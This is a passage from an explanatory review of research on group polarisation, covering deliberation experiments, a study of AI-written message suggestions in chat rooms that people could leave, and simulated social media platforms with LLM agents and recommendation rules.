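where S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.60 to 0.65 scores +0.05, and one that moves from 0.60 to 0.55 scores −0.05. The measure has an odd feature: a group that swings from 0.6 all the way to 0.1 counts as having moderated, although it ends up more extreme.

Groups polarised in 45% of cases. The average score was −0.022, a very slight move towards the middle. The typical individual moved by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale, but people did not move consistently towards the side their group already favoured. The five online events gave almost the same results as the rest.

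These groups were drawn at random from the public, so most would have contained people from both sides. The figures are good evidence that deliberation does not routinely polarise mixed groups, but we can learn little from them about like-minded ones. Luskin and colleagues also propose that frequent polarisation is a sign that a discussion was not very deliberative. That may be a useful warning for organisers, but if polarised discussions don't count as proper deliberation, no result could show that deliberation polarises people.

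Their explanation of why Deliberative Polls perform well is more useful to designers. Participants do not have to reach a joint decision, and moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer or voting by a show of hands. Instead, they discuss what a policy would do and whether that would be good. This makes it harder for people to compare positions, which should reduce polarisation if social comparison drives it. In Colorado, by contrast, Schkade and his colleagues asked each group to try to agree on an answer. None of the Finnish groups had to make a joint decision, but those without rules still polarised, so leaving out a joint decision is evidently not enough to prevent polarisation.

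The best-known Deliberative Poll on partisan division is America in One Room. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters from around the United States to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five major, contentious issues in mixed groups. Compared with a control group that stayed at home, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy, and affective polarisation fell. But the event combined briefing, experts, moderators and contact with opponents, so it can't show how much the mixing contributed.

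### Like-minded groups that moderated over money

A recent preprint, *Deliberation and Polarization*, describes a laboratory experiment in which like-minded groups became more moderate. Each of the 216 participants divided ten points, worth 50 cents each, between themselves and an organisation that helps refugee children with their schoolwork. They chose alone, then discussed the choice and voted in groups of five, then chose alone again. Some groups were made up of people whose first choices were similar, and others were mixed.

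Discussion moved decisions towards a fair division in both kinds of group, whether the group had to agree unanimously or took the middle vote. In mixed groups, selfish participants gave up the most, while generous ones kept slightly more than before.

This is a counterexample to the idea that like-minded discussion always makes people more extreme. But sharing money has an obvious fair answer, an equal split, which even selfish people recognise and a group can settle on without much argument. Immigration policy has no such answer. The effect also disappeared as soon as participants chose alone again, which suggests that they had gone along with a norm without adopting it. By contrast, the opponents of immigration in the Finnish experiment still held their more permissive views three weeks later.

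### The case for like-minded groups

On the evidence so far, mixed groups with rules are the best choice if the only aim is to bring opinions closer together. Defenders of like-minded groups think this aim is too narrow. In 1994 the American political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who was probably the first to write about deliberation in enclaves, called for "enclaves of protected discourse and action" as part of a just society. Like Sunstein when he defended some like-minded groups, she was concerned about people with little power.

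Christopher Karpowitz and two colleagues developed the argument in 2009. As *Disagreement and Deliberation* summarises it, members of a disempowered group may find it easier to identify their own needs and interests when they talk among themselves. They can then take a clearer case into the wider public debate, which makes that debate more inclusive. On this view, the system as a whole needs to bring different opinions together, but not every conversation within it has to.

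Karpowitz and his colleagues studied a consensus conference, a structured format for citizen discussion, among people from marginalised groups. Participants came away knowing more about the subject, trusting others more and feeling more capable, and their opinions did not polarise. But income and ethnic background, not opinion, defined these groups. People with low incomes may disagree about a great deal, so a group of them can argue far more than a group selected because its members all oppose immigration.

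The immigration experiment included groups that did share an opinion. In *Talking with like-minded people*, Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017) looked at participants who had fewer resources and might therefore find political disagreement harder to face. These participants felt that discussion was more equal in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. However, participants with more resources tended to be more active in both kinds of group, so participation remained unequal. Feeling more equal is still a modest benefit for people who would otherwise say nothing.

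Researchers also disagree about whether becoming more extreme is a bad outcome. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) object to treating polarisation as suspicious and moderation as desirable. In the immigration experiment, people who became more extreme did not differ in social background, thinking or emotional profile from those who became more moderate. This suggests that polarisation does not happen only to ignorant or hot-headed people. A person may hear good arguments and reasonably end up more certain.

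The argument is strongest for people who lack power and will later meet those who disagree with them, and weaker for confident partisans who talk only to each other. Karpowitz and his colleagues wanted discussion among the disempowered to feed into discussion among a wider public, and organisers of a citizens' event can schedule both. An ordinary group chat has no second stage, and its members may join to avoid people who disagree with them.

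## AI-written message suggestions in groups that people can leave

Unlike members of most online groups, participants in the English and Finnish experiments could not change groups. When people can leave, the wording of messages can affect who stays, and so can software that writes some of those messages.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports a Carnegie Mellon University study that tested AI-written message suggestions in groups that people could leave. The researchers recruited 711 people in the United States for 80 online sessions of about nine people each.

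Participants first rated their agreement with seven political statements on a seven-point scale. The software picked the statement that most divided each session's participants and randomly assigned them to chat rooms of two to four people. It picked immigration most often, in 18 sessions, and never picked the statement about teaching evolution. Participants were anonymous and could not see one another's ratings.

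After a minute of introductions, people talked in their rooms for four three-minute rounds. Between rounds, they had a minute to decide whether to stay, move to another room or open a new one. Before deciding, they could read the other rooms' conversations and see who was there. Anyone who ended up alone in a room talked to a chatbot.

Each session had one of four conditions, with 20 sessions in each:

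- No help: participants wrote all their own messages.
- Individual assistance: OpenAI's GPT-4o, an LLM that newer models have since overtaken, suggested messages based on the participant's own stance.
- Relational assistance: the same LLM also took into account the stances of the other people in the room.
- Written instruction: participants had no AI, but a tutorial taught them the relational approach and the screen kept reminding them of it.

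In the AI conditions, a suggestion appeared above the box where participants typed. They could send it with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

The instructions for individual assistance told the LLM to reinforce the person's stance "even if it is divisive" and not to seek compromise. The instructions for relational assistance told it to keep to the person's view while acknowledging what others had said, finding common ground or using a cooperative tone. The two sets of instructions were otherwise almost identical, including a limit of about 20 words per suggestion. Both told the LLM to push the person's point halfway through the conversation and to summarise or "double down" near the end, so even the relational version was not purely conciliatory.

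Huq and colleagues give examples of suggested messages for a participant who opposes stricter immigration rules. The individual suggestion described "fear-driven narratives" as a distraction from practical solutions. The relational suggestion, for a room full of people who disagreed with the participant, started with agreement that children's safety matters, then added that migrants can enrich a community.

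### Measuring who talks to whom

Huq and colleagues measured opinion-based segregation using stance assortativity, the correlation between the stances of people in the same room. The method comes from research on networks, where Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* proposed measures of this kind for traits such as age. For example, *The structure and function of complex networks* cites data showing a strong correlation between the ages of partners in couples.

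When all the rooms are the same size, the calculation is

stance assortativity = average of (a − m)(b − m) over pairs in the same room ÷ average of (a − m)² over all people,

where a and b are two people's stances and m is the average stance in the session. If rooms differ in size, people with more partners count for more.

Suppose six people have stances of 1, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 7 on the seven-point scale. The average stance is 4, and the six stances differ from it by −3, −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The squares of these differences average 5.67, which is the denominator of the fraction.

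If the six sort themselves into {1, 2, 2} and {6, 6, 7}, everyone talks only to people on their own side. The two people in each pair differ from the average in the same direction, so all the products are positive. The products average 5.33, and stance assortativity is 5.33 ÷ 5.67, or about 0.94. If the six regroup as {1, 6, 7} and {2, 2, 6}, most pairs have one positive and one negative difference. The products now average −2.17, and stance assortativity is about −0.38.

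Huq and colleagues describe zero as random mixing, but in small sessions random mixing gives a slightly negative average, because nobody can be their own partner. The average is −0.2 across all the ways of splitting these six people into two groups of three, and it would be about −0.13 with nine people. A session at zero is therefore already a little more segregated than chance, though this does not affect comparisons between conditions.

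### Who ended up with whom

The table shows the average change per round in the three conditions of the main experiment, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Measure | No help | Individual assistance | Relational assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance assortativity | +0.017 | +0.007 | −0.039 |
| Distance between stances within a room | −0.029 | −0.076 | +0.039 |
| Distance between the rooms' average stances | +0.108 | +0.292 | +0.048 |
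| Conversation partners per person | +0.36 | +0.54 | +0.33 |

Without AI suggestions, stance assortativity rose so little that chance could easily explain it. Freedom to leave did not turn the rooms into echo chambers, at least among strangers who had about 15 minutes to talk. The rooms' average stances did move apart, though, so there was some sorting. The same process can run for much longer on a simulated platform.

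Relational assistance reduced segregation by 0.056 a round compared with no help (margin of error 0.017 to 0.095). The researchers observed each session at five points, so a steady trend would add up to a difference of about 0.22 by the end, roughly a sixth of the distance between the two arrangements in the example. This effect is modest but real for such a short conversation. The difference between relational and individual assistance was 0.046 a round. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty.

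Individual assistance did not significantly change stance assortativity, the measure of segregation, but it widened the distance between rooms. At the estimated rate, the rooms' averages would move about 1.2 points apart over the session, compared with 0.4 points without assistance. Rooms can move apart without segregation rising because the two measures treat small rooms differently.

Suppose the person with a stance of 7 in the example moves to a room alone. The other five have an average stance of 3.4, so the rooms are 3.6 points apart, not far below the 4.7 points in the fully sorted arrangement. But stance assortativity is −0.25, because the person who left has no partners and drops out of the correlation, which then covers only the five people in the mixed room. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. With individual assistance, people had more conversation partners but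 the number of rooms did not change significantly, which suggests that a few rooms grew large while others stayed small.

This also helps explain a change in the paper's conclusions. The first version, from October 2025, covered the 557 people in the main experiment and concluded that individual assistance led users to segregate. The current version, from November 2026, finds segregation largely unchanged. Both versions give the same estimate for individual assistance, −0.010 a round compared with no help, which is indistinguishable from zero. The first conclusion is defensible if segregation means the distance between rooms, but not if it means stance assortativity. The later wording is better, and people who cite the paper as evidence that personal AI assistants drive users into echo chambers are relying on a claim from the first version that the current one no longer makes.

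Each session provides only one network, so twenty sessions per condition is a small sample for a question about whole networks. The mix of topics also differed by chance between conditions. Five individual-assistance sessions discussed whether schools were indoctrinating children with LGBT messages, compared with one in each of the other two conditions. Seven relational sessions discussed immigration, compared with four in each of the others. These differences are not statistically significant, but some topics may divide people more than others.

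### Did a friendlier tone keep rooms mixed?

Huq and colleagues explain the result by arguing that relational suggestions made conversations more positive, which encouraged people with different opinions to stay together. There is good evidence that the suggestions improved the tone, but weaker evidence that the tone kept people together.

The researchers measured tone with VADER, a program that scores the emotion in a text from −1 to 1 using a word list and a few rules. Groups without help began at about 0.10, and groups with relational assistance scored 0.14 higher. The increase under individual assistance was about half as large and not statistically significant.

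Many people used few or none of the suggestions. The AI supplied 37.0% of messages under relational assistance and 45.1% under individual assistance, and participants rarely edited what it wrote. A separate program that rates comments for respect gave messages an average score of 0.666 under relational assistance and 0.585 without help. Messages that people wrote themselves under relational assistance averaged 0.608. Most of the increase therefore came from the AI's text rather than from people writing more respectfully themselves.

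Individual assistance did not make people ruder, despite the instruction about divisiveness. Messages in those sessions scored lower for toxicity than messages without help, and higher for respect and compassion. Perhaps GPT-4o's tendency to produce polite text kept it from following the instruction fully. The experiment does not show what happens when AI helps people write abusive messages.

Without AI help, conversation became less pleasant as disagreement grew. A person's tone fell by 0.028 for each point of distance between their stance and those of the others in the room. Relational assistance cancelled almost all of that fall. Individual assistance appeared to cancel three-quarters of it, although that estimate was not statistically significant. The two kinds of assistance had effects on tone that were too similar to explain why only one of them reduced segregation.

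The link between tone and mixing is a bigger difficulty. In the model that predicts how diverse a room will be in the next round, more positive conversation predicts a wider range of opinion only in rooms with more than about 30 messages in a round. Below that, it predicts a narrower range. The average room had about 17 messages, so in a typical room the relationship is the opposite of the one proposed. The threshold is imprecise, and the busiest rooms tend to be the largest, so their share of all participants is bigger than their share of all rooms. Even so, these results only weakly support the idea that friendliness holds mixed groups together.

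A separate analysis of whole sessions fits the explanation better. In it, segregation falls when conversation is both busy and positive, and the AI has almost no effect on segregation beyond its effects on tone and the number of messages. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of assistance, not the tone, so the link between tone and segregation may arise because people who get on well both choose to stay together and write more positive messages.

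The people who used the suggestions most did not end up in more diverse groups. Huq and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect works through the group, since one person's friendly message can keep someone else from leaving. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the suggestions affected sorting in some other way. The random assignment gives decent evidence that relational assistance reduced segregation, but much less evidence of how it did so.

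### Asking people to do it themselves

If the relational approach works because it is considerate, people might not need AI to follow it. Huq and colleagues tested this in the 20 sessions with written instructions and found no detectable effect on segregation. They conclude that having AI supply the wording contributed to the approach's effect.

This could be true because clicking a suggestion takes much less effort than writing a gracious reply. A participant who has three minutes to follow a chat, think of a reply and type it may not also manage to acknowledge an opponent gracefully. Clicking also produces the friendly message straight away, whereas an instruction only works if the participant remembers it and knows how to apply it.

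This comparison is less reliable than the one between the main conditions because the researchers added the instruction sessions later, so participants in the main experiment, in July and August 2025, could not have been assigned to them. Different people may have signed up for the later sessions, or the news may have changed how participants felt about the topics. With only 20 sessions, a moderate effect could also go undetected. The result is therefore consistent with the instructions having no effect, but also with them working somewhat less well than AI.

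The null result does not contradict the Finnish experiment on compulsory Swedish. In that experiment, a moderator could enforce the rules, and the researchers measured changes in opinion, while the Carnegie Mellon team measured which people stayed in groups together. But the Carnegie Mellon experiment does not support the idea that a platform can keep groups mixed by displaying a few tips on civility.

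### Sorting without changing minds

Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point during a session. The fall in segregation therefore came from people moving between rooms, not from people in the same room coming to agree. The experiment provides little evidence about group polarisation or issue polarisation, and its results do not cover feelings towards the parties.

If AI suggestions stop people from drifting into like-minded groups, they may later prevent some of the polarising effect that such groups had in England. Nobody has tested both steps in one experiment. People who stay in a mixed group because the conversation is pleasant may also be avoiding the disagreements that would teach them something. Huq and colleagues raise the possibility that a positive style could hide real disagreement.

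The individual condition is also an unusual version of personal AI help. Its instructions called for firmness, whereas a typical writing assistant might just correct grammar or make a message clearer. This doesn't weaken the comparison between relational assistance and no help, but we can't infer from the experiment how ordinary AI editing affects segregation.

Relational assistance relied on information that a real platform may not have. The LLM received everyone's survey answers, although participants could not see them. A chat app would have to ask its users for their political opinions or infer them from their messages, and many users would object to either. A suggestion worded to accommodate an opponent might also reveal to the user that someone in the room disagrees with them.

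### Who speaks, and what they choose to say

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested a larger range of writing tools in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. In January 2025 they put a representative sample of 680 Americans into groups of five on a Reddit-like discussion site. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: whether cats are smarter than dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. People could not change groups, so the experiment is about how they participated, not how they sorted themselves into groups.

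Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools, all of which used GPT-4o:

- a chat assistant for questions and ideas
- conversation starters, which suggested ways to begin a reply
- feedback on draft comments
- reply suggestions, which offered one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing reply to a comment

All four tools made comments longer. The average comment had 28.6 words with the chat assistant, compared with 18.8 without AI. But only the conversation starters made participation noticeably more even, which Møller and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 (one person writes every comment) to 1 (everyone writes the same number). More even participation is useful because quiet members may hold views that the others lack. In the Finnish immigration experiment, moderators worked to even out participation.

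However, participants with conversation starters or the chat assistant rated other people's comments as less informative than participants without AI did, and all four tools led to more "dislike" reactions. People with conversation starters also rated the replies to their own comments 0.29 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for age, party and other characteristics. Of the four tools, reply suggestions had the highest ratings on this measure, at least as high as those in groups without AI.

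The reply suggestions are the most similar to the Carnegie Mellon tools, and they show what people choose when AI offers all three stances. Participants selected 1,197 replies, of which 48.6% agreed with the comment and 21.4% disagreed. On basic income, the political topic, 51.3% agreed, compared with 43.3% on cats and dogs. Møller and colleagues suggest that people avoid divisive positions on controversial subjects. However, the difference between those two topics is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and people chose which comments to answer, so they may have replied more often to comments they liked.

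A preference for agreement could have opposite effects in mixed and like-minded groups. In a mixed group, agreeing replies may keep the conversation pleasant and make people less likely to leave. In a like-minded group, a button that produces agreement in one click could lead members to approve of and restate their shared opinion more often. This should make the group more extreme, through both social comparison and repeated expression. Møller and colleagues did not group people by opinion or track their views on basic income, so we can't tell from their experiment whether this happens.

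Participants in groups with AI tools suspected between 38% and 44% of the others in their group of using AI, compared with about 14% among participants without the tools. Many complained that AI-written comments sounded generic or robotic. Relational assistance may therefore do less to hold longer-lasting groups together if members suspect that the sender of a friendly message only clicked a button.

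### Suggestions on real platforms

AI-written wording is already common outside experiments. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Durai and colleagues studied millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, liberal-leaning users wrote more liberal comments and conservative-leaning users wrote more conservative ones, while the discussion became more emotionally moderate. These results resemble those of individual assistance at Carnegie Mellon, which produced firm but fairly polite messages. The Reddit study covers far more people and a much longer period, but it is observational, and political events could also have changed what people wrote. For example, ChatGPT came out three weeks after the 2022 US midterm elections.

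An AI tool can also add a political slant of its own. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that when several families of LLMs were asked to edit texts on contested topics, they shifted the meaning, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. In an ordinary chat group, this could move messages from both sides in the same direction. Stance assortativity would not detect this shift, because adding the same amount to every person's stance leaves the correlation unchanged.

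## Simulated platforms that connect similar people

In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, people moved between rooms without guidance. Large platforms also suggest whom to follow or befriend, and their software may favour people who resemble the user. The ideal test would randomly assign users to see suggestions of either similar or dissimilar people, then follow both groups for months. Outsiders can rarely run such a test because only the platform controls the suggestions. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), platforms increasingly restrict research partnerships and access to their data. Researchers can use a browser extension to change what users see, but that takes money, programming skill and willing participants.

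Many researchers therefore build simulated platforms, where they can control every suggestion and rerun the same network under a different rule. Each simulated user may follow one line of arithmetic, be played by an LLM, or use something in between. The results show what would happen if people behaved like the simulated users, but not whether real people do.

### How averaging splits a population

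One of the simplest simulations is the bounded-confidence model, which Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause set out in 2002. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, each person considers all the opinions within a distance e of their own, including their own, and moves to the average:

new opinion of person i = average of all opinions x_j for which |x_j − x_i| ≤ e

Everyone moves at the same time. The distance e represents tolerance, since people ignore anyone further away than that. Software that showed people only those within e of them would have the same effect, however tolerant its users were.

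If five people hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and e is 0.25, the first two hear only each other and both move to 0.1. The last two likewise move to 0.9, and the person at 0.5 hears nobody else and stays there. The three remaining opinions are 0.4 apart, which is more than e, so nothing changes after the first round.

If e is 0.35, the person in the middle and the people at 0.2 and 0.8 can hear one another, and all five reach consensus in five rounds:

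| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Persons 1 and 5 started too far from the middle to be influenced by it, and came within range only because their neighbours drew them inwards. Without the person at 0.5, the other four would split into camps at 0.1 and 0.9, even with the larger tolerance. Software that stopped suggesting moderates could therefore divide a population that would otherwise have agreed. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) reports the general result that, in models of this kind, people's tolerance of disagreement determines whether they reach consensus, form clusters or fragment.

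When e is 0.25, everyone ends up hearing only people who agree with them, but nobody becomes more extreme. Opinions range from 0 to 1 at the start and from 0.1 to 0.9 at the end. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, falls from 0.136 to 0.128. Many simulation studies measure polarisation by variance, which would not show this split.

### What makes simulated opinions more extreme

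An average always lies within the range of its inputs, so averaging opinions never moves anyone beyond the most extreme starting opinion. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, prove a version of this limit for a related model in which people also keep giving some weight to their original opinion. Like simple conformity, averaging alone can't explain group polarisation.

For opinions to grow more extreme, a modeller has to add another assumption, such as reinforcement, in which agreement makes people more certain. Suppose two people have opinions of 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. They meet at 0.7, and agreeing then makes each 10% more extreme, moving them to 0.77. After another round they are at 0.85, beyond where either started. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, credit Baumann and colleagues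 with showing in 2020 that reinforcement, combined with a preference for similar contacts, can turn consensus into polarisation.

Another option is confirmation bias, where people accept arguments for their own side more easily than arguments against it. The opinions of two people who read the same balanced feed can then move apart.

In both simulations, opinions grow more extreme because of a rule the modeller chose. Such simulations can show how the effect would spread through a network, but evidence that contact with like-minded people makes people more extreme has to come from experiments with people.

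### Suggesting people to follow

In 2021 Fernando Santos, Yphtach Lelkes and Simon Levin simulated a network in which new links tended to form between people who already had many contacts in common. Many "people you may know" suggestions follow similar logic. The rule ignored opinions, but it still produced networks in which opinions polarised more easily. A platform could therefore create echo chambers without knowing anything about its users' politics. Linking people who shared few contacts moderated opinions, even when some of the simulated people reacted to opposing views by moving further away from them.

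Federico Cinus and colleagues found in 2022 that simulated recommendations strengthened echo chambers substantially only if people already tended to have like-minded contacts. If the network already consisted of echo chambers, the recommendations made almost no difference. These findings held under both the bounded-confidence model and a very different model of how opinions change.

In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), Franco, Couto, Santos and colleagues compared recommending links between people with similar opinions and between people with shared contacts. Opinions varied more widely when new links depended strongly on similar opinions, while relying on shared contacts broke the network into more separate pieces and tended to make it lean towards one side of the issue. A platform that replaced one rule with the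 other might only exchange one problem for another, but Franco and colleagues think a suitable combination could help moderate opinions coexist.

Jiang and colleagues used a much stricter rule in their simulation. They gave 50 simulated people opinions taken from Reddit comments on gun control or abortion. After every round, each person linked to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to that person's original view. Echo chambers formed in all three kinds of starting network, and the researchers concluded that the linking rule caused them. Echo chambers are almost bound to form if everyone always links to the five most similar people, so the result is weak evidence about a platform whose suggestions favour similar people only slightly.

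A more useful result is that the simulated people's opinions ended up closer together in runs where an LLM wrote all their views than in runs where they all used an averaging formula. The final variance of opinion on gun control was 0.26 with the LLM and 0.62 with the formula, and on abortion it was 0.35 and 0.58. The simulated people in the LLM runs moved much further from their original positions, so they ended up in echo chambers while the population's opinions drew closer together.

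Recommendations can also polarise people by showing them more posts. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), simulated users who received recommendations became more polarised and more extreme than those who heard only from their existing contacts, but they also saw more posts in each round. When both groups saw the same number of posts, the differences shrank but did not disappear. A simulation that doesn't control for the number of posts can therefore make similar content seem more polarising than it is.

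Field evidence on friend suggestions is scarce. In 2022 researchers audited Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature with automated accounts that started by following American politicians. Accounts that accepted the suggestions ended up in tightly connected neighbourhoods structured like echo chambers, much as the work on shared contacts would predict. But their networks were more politically mixed than those of accounts that found new people through the accounts they already followed. Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so the audit covers only sorting. Nobody outside the platforms appears to have randomised friend suggestions to real users.

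### Five hundred simulated users

Formulas leave out what people say to one another. Since about 2023, researchers have addressed this by using an LLM to play each user. These simulated users, or agents, read posts, write their own and decide whom to follow.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 agents. Each agent had the age, party, religion and other characteristics of a respondent to the American National Election Studies, and an LLM added details such as a job and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another agent. Its feed contained five posts from accounts it followed and five from other accounts. GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from 2024, made the agents' decisions.

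The agents followed mostly their own side. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

E–I index = (links across groups − links within groups) ÷ all links

The index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of links were within a group. Unlike stance assortativity, the index doesn't correct for links that would fall within a group by chance, but 92% is still very high for a population with two large parties.

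Larooij and Törnberg are not quite right to say that this happened without a recommendation algorithm. The platform used a simple ranking algorithm, which made the five posts from other accounts more likely to appear if they had many reposts. But the agents were no less segregated in a version that showed those posts in order of time, so the ranking did not cause the segregation.

That version was one of six remedies:

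- **Chronological order** did not reduce segregation. It spread attention more evenly, and the most popular agent's following fell from an average of 203 to 56. But it also strengthened the link between extreme views and popularity.
- **Showing less of what was already popular** also spread attention more evenly, but had no measurable effect on segregation.
- **Showing more posts from the other party** had little effect on anything.
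- **Bridging**, which favoured posts that software rated highly for empathy and reasoning, moved the E–I index to −0.74. It also weakened the link between extreme views and popularity, but concentrated attention on a small number of posts.
- **Hiding follower and repost counts** barely affected segregation, though agents followed and reposted more.
- **Hiding biographies** when agents decided whom to follow also made very little difference.

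Bridging was the most successful, but about 87% of links were still within a group. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper that Törnberg co-wrote, reported better results for a bridging feed, which increased contact between parties and made the agents' language less toxic. The two results are compatible, since agents may reply politely to opponents without following them.

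Larooij and Törnberg describe their remedies as upper bounds, because each was more extreme than a commercial platform would accept. But the four remedies that changed the feed affected only the five posts from accounts that agents did not follow. The other half of the feed still came from accounts that agents had chosen to follow. A platform could rank that half differently too, so the simulation does not establish a limit on what better ranking can achieve.

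The researchers repeated the basic simulation with two other LLMs and found the same general patterns, so the echo chambers are less likely to be a quirk of one model. But all three models may misrepresent people in the same way. An LLM playing a Republican may choose whom to follow based on a stereotype of Republicans, and it has also been trained on a lot of writing about echo chambers. In a separate critique, Törnberg and Christopher Barrie argue that outside observers can't distinguish behaviour that emerges among LLM agents from behaviour learned from the LLMs' training data.

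Larger simulations have also produced polarisation. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* by Piao and colleagues, in which thousands of LLM agents formed their own networks and became polarised. But they also cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of LLM agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers gave the agents a confirmation bias. LLM agents can therefore end up polarised or in agreement, depending on how researchers set them up.

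### Similar, random or opposing neighbours

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt and analysed one such simulation in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*. In the original, by Chenxi Wang and co-authors (2025), LLM agents receive some of their neighbours' opinions each day, store them in memory and update their own. The network is fixed, so each agent keeps the same contacts throughout.

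In the original setup, agents heard the neighbours whose opinions were most like their own. Sarangi and colleagues also tried random neighbours and neighbours with opposing views, with five runs of each. The table shows the results for a network in which a few agents have many links. The starting values come from the changes the researchers report.

| Neighbours heard | Final variance of beliefs | Correlation between agents and their neighbours |
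|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 2.13 | −0.20 |
| Similar | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.43 | 0.45 |
| Opposing | 1.80 | 0.41 |

Hearing from similar neighbours raised the variance by 0.59, and hearing from random neighbours raised it by 0.30, so about half of the increase occurred without any selection of similar views. Hearing from opposing neighbours reduced the variance below its starting level.

The correlation between agents' stances and their neighbours' stances rose by about the same amount in all three cases. This measure is closely related to stance assortativity, and a high value usually suggests an echo chamber. With fixed contacts, however, it also rises when neighbours who disagree persuade each other. A high correlation can therefore result from either segregation or persuasion, and a platform that tried only to lower it could discourage agreement.

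Opposing views had a large effect in Sarangi and colleagues' simulation but almost none on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. Sarangi and colleagues fixed the agents' contacts and measured their opinions, while Larooij and Törnberg measured whom agents chose to follow. If both are right, showing people opposing posts could moderate their opinions without changing their choice of contacts. Field experiments on feeds test whether opposing posts moderate the opinions of real users.

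Sarangi and colleagues then changed details unrelated to whom agents hear from. They put the agents on a Twitter-like platform with posts, replies, reposts and likes. Variance rose by 0.86, so the echo chambers did not depend on the original setup's simple exchange of opinions. But the prompts also included each agent's own previous opinion. Without it, variance rose by 0.56. With a simpler kind of memory, variance rose by 0.51 when the prompts included the previous opinion and by 0.26 when they did not.

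Removing the reminder reduced the final variance by 0.30, almost exactly as much as replacing similar neighbours with random ones had in the earlier test. An easily missed line in the prompt therefore mattered as much as the recommendation rule the simulation was meant to study. People may become more extreme when reminded of their stated views, as research on repeated expression suggests, but nobody set the strength of this effect in the simulation to match human data.

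The results also depended on the LLM. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, variance still rose, but agents did not come to resemble their neighbours. If the researchers had used only Qwen, they would have reported polarisation without echo chambers.

### How fragile are the results?

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that this is a general problem. In their most striking example, presenting the same description of an agent's character as a bullet list instead of a paragraph changed how often agents cooperated by 76 percentage points. With another LLM, the difference was about 1 point. The test used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or exploit the other, so it shows how sensitive LLM agents can be but doesn't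 provide evidence about echo chambers.

Their echo-chamber test had much less dramatic results. In each run, 100 agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI for 15 rounds, and each version of the test was run 30 times. The researchers fixed the agents' opinions, so the test measures who interacts with whom and can't show whether anyone becomes more extreme. Changing how much agents remembered or how often they were active made no significant difference. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five raised stance assortativity, the tendency to interact with agents who hold similar views, from 0.247 to 0.277.

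The starting network had a larger effect. Ye and colleagues compared three networks with slightly different levels of segregation. In the least segregated one, 46% of replies and reposts went to agents on the same side, compared with 54% in the other two. If an echo chamber were defined as anything above 50%, those two networks would qualify and the least segregated one would not.

This sensitivity isn't necessarily a flaw, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Real networks also differ, and Cinus and colleagues had already found that the starting network matters. Ye and colleagues also built networks with the same range of starting segregation as the middle one and varied which agents held the best-connected positions. In these networks, 69% to 76% of interactions were within a side, compared with 54% in the middle network, even when they assigned the positions at random. It is harder to explain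 why networks that should have been similar gave quite different results, and the paper offers no reason.

The title of the critique therefore overstates its evidence on echo chambers. LLM agents with partisan identities tend to cluster across many set-ups, and this looks fairly secure as a finding about such agents. The size of the effect is much less secure, as is the ranking of remedies, which rests on differences of a few hundredths of an index.

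Repeating a simulation with different prompts can't show whether its agents resemble people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared the two. The study asked 391 people for their opinion on basic income, penalty shoot-outs in football or weight-loss drugs, showed them three comments from other people, and asked again. It then gave LLMs the same information and each person's profile, and asked them to predict the second answer. The comments moved people slightly towards more balanced positions, and the LLMs were poor at simulating these changes. Most simulations of opinion repeat this kind of update thousands of times, so even small errors could accumulate.

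### Real people among simulated ones

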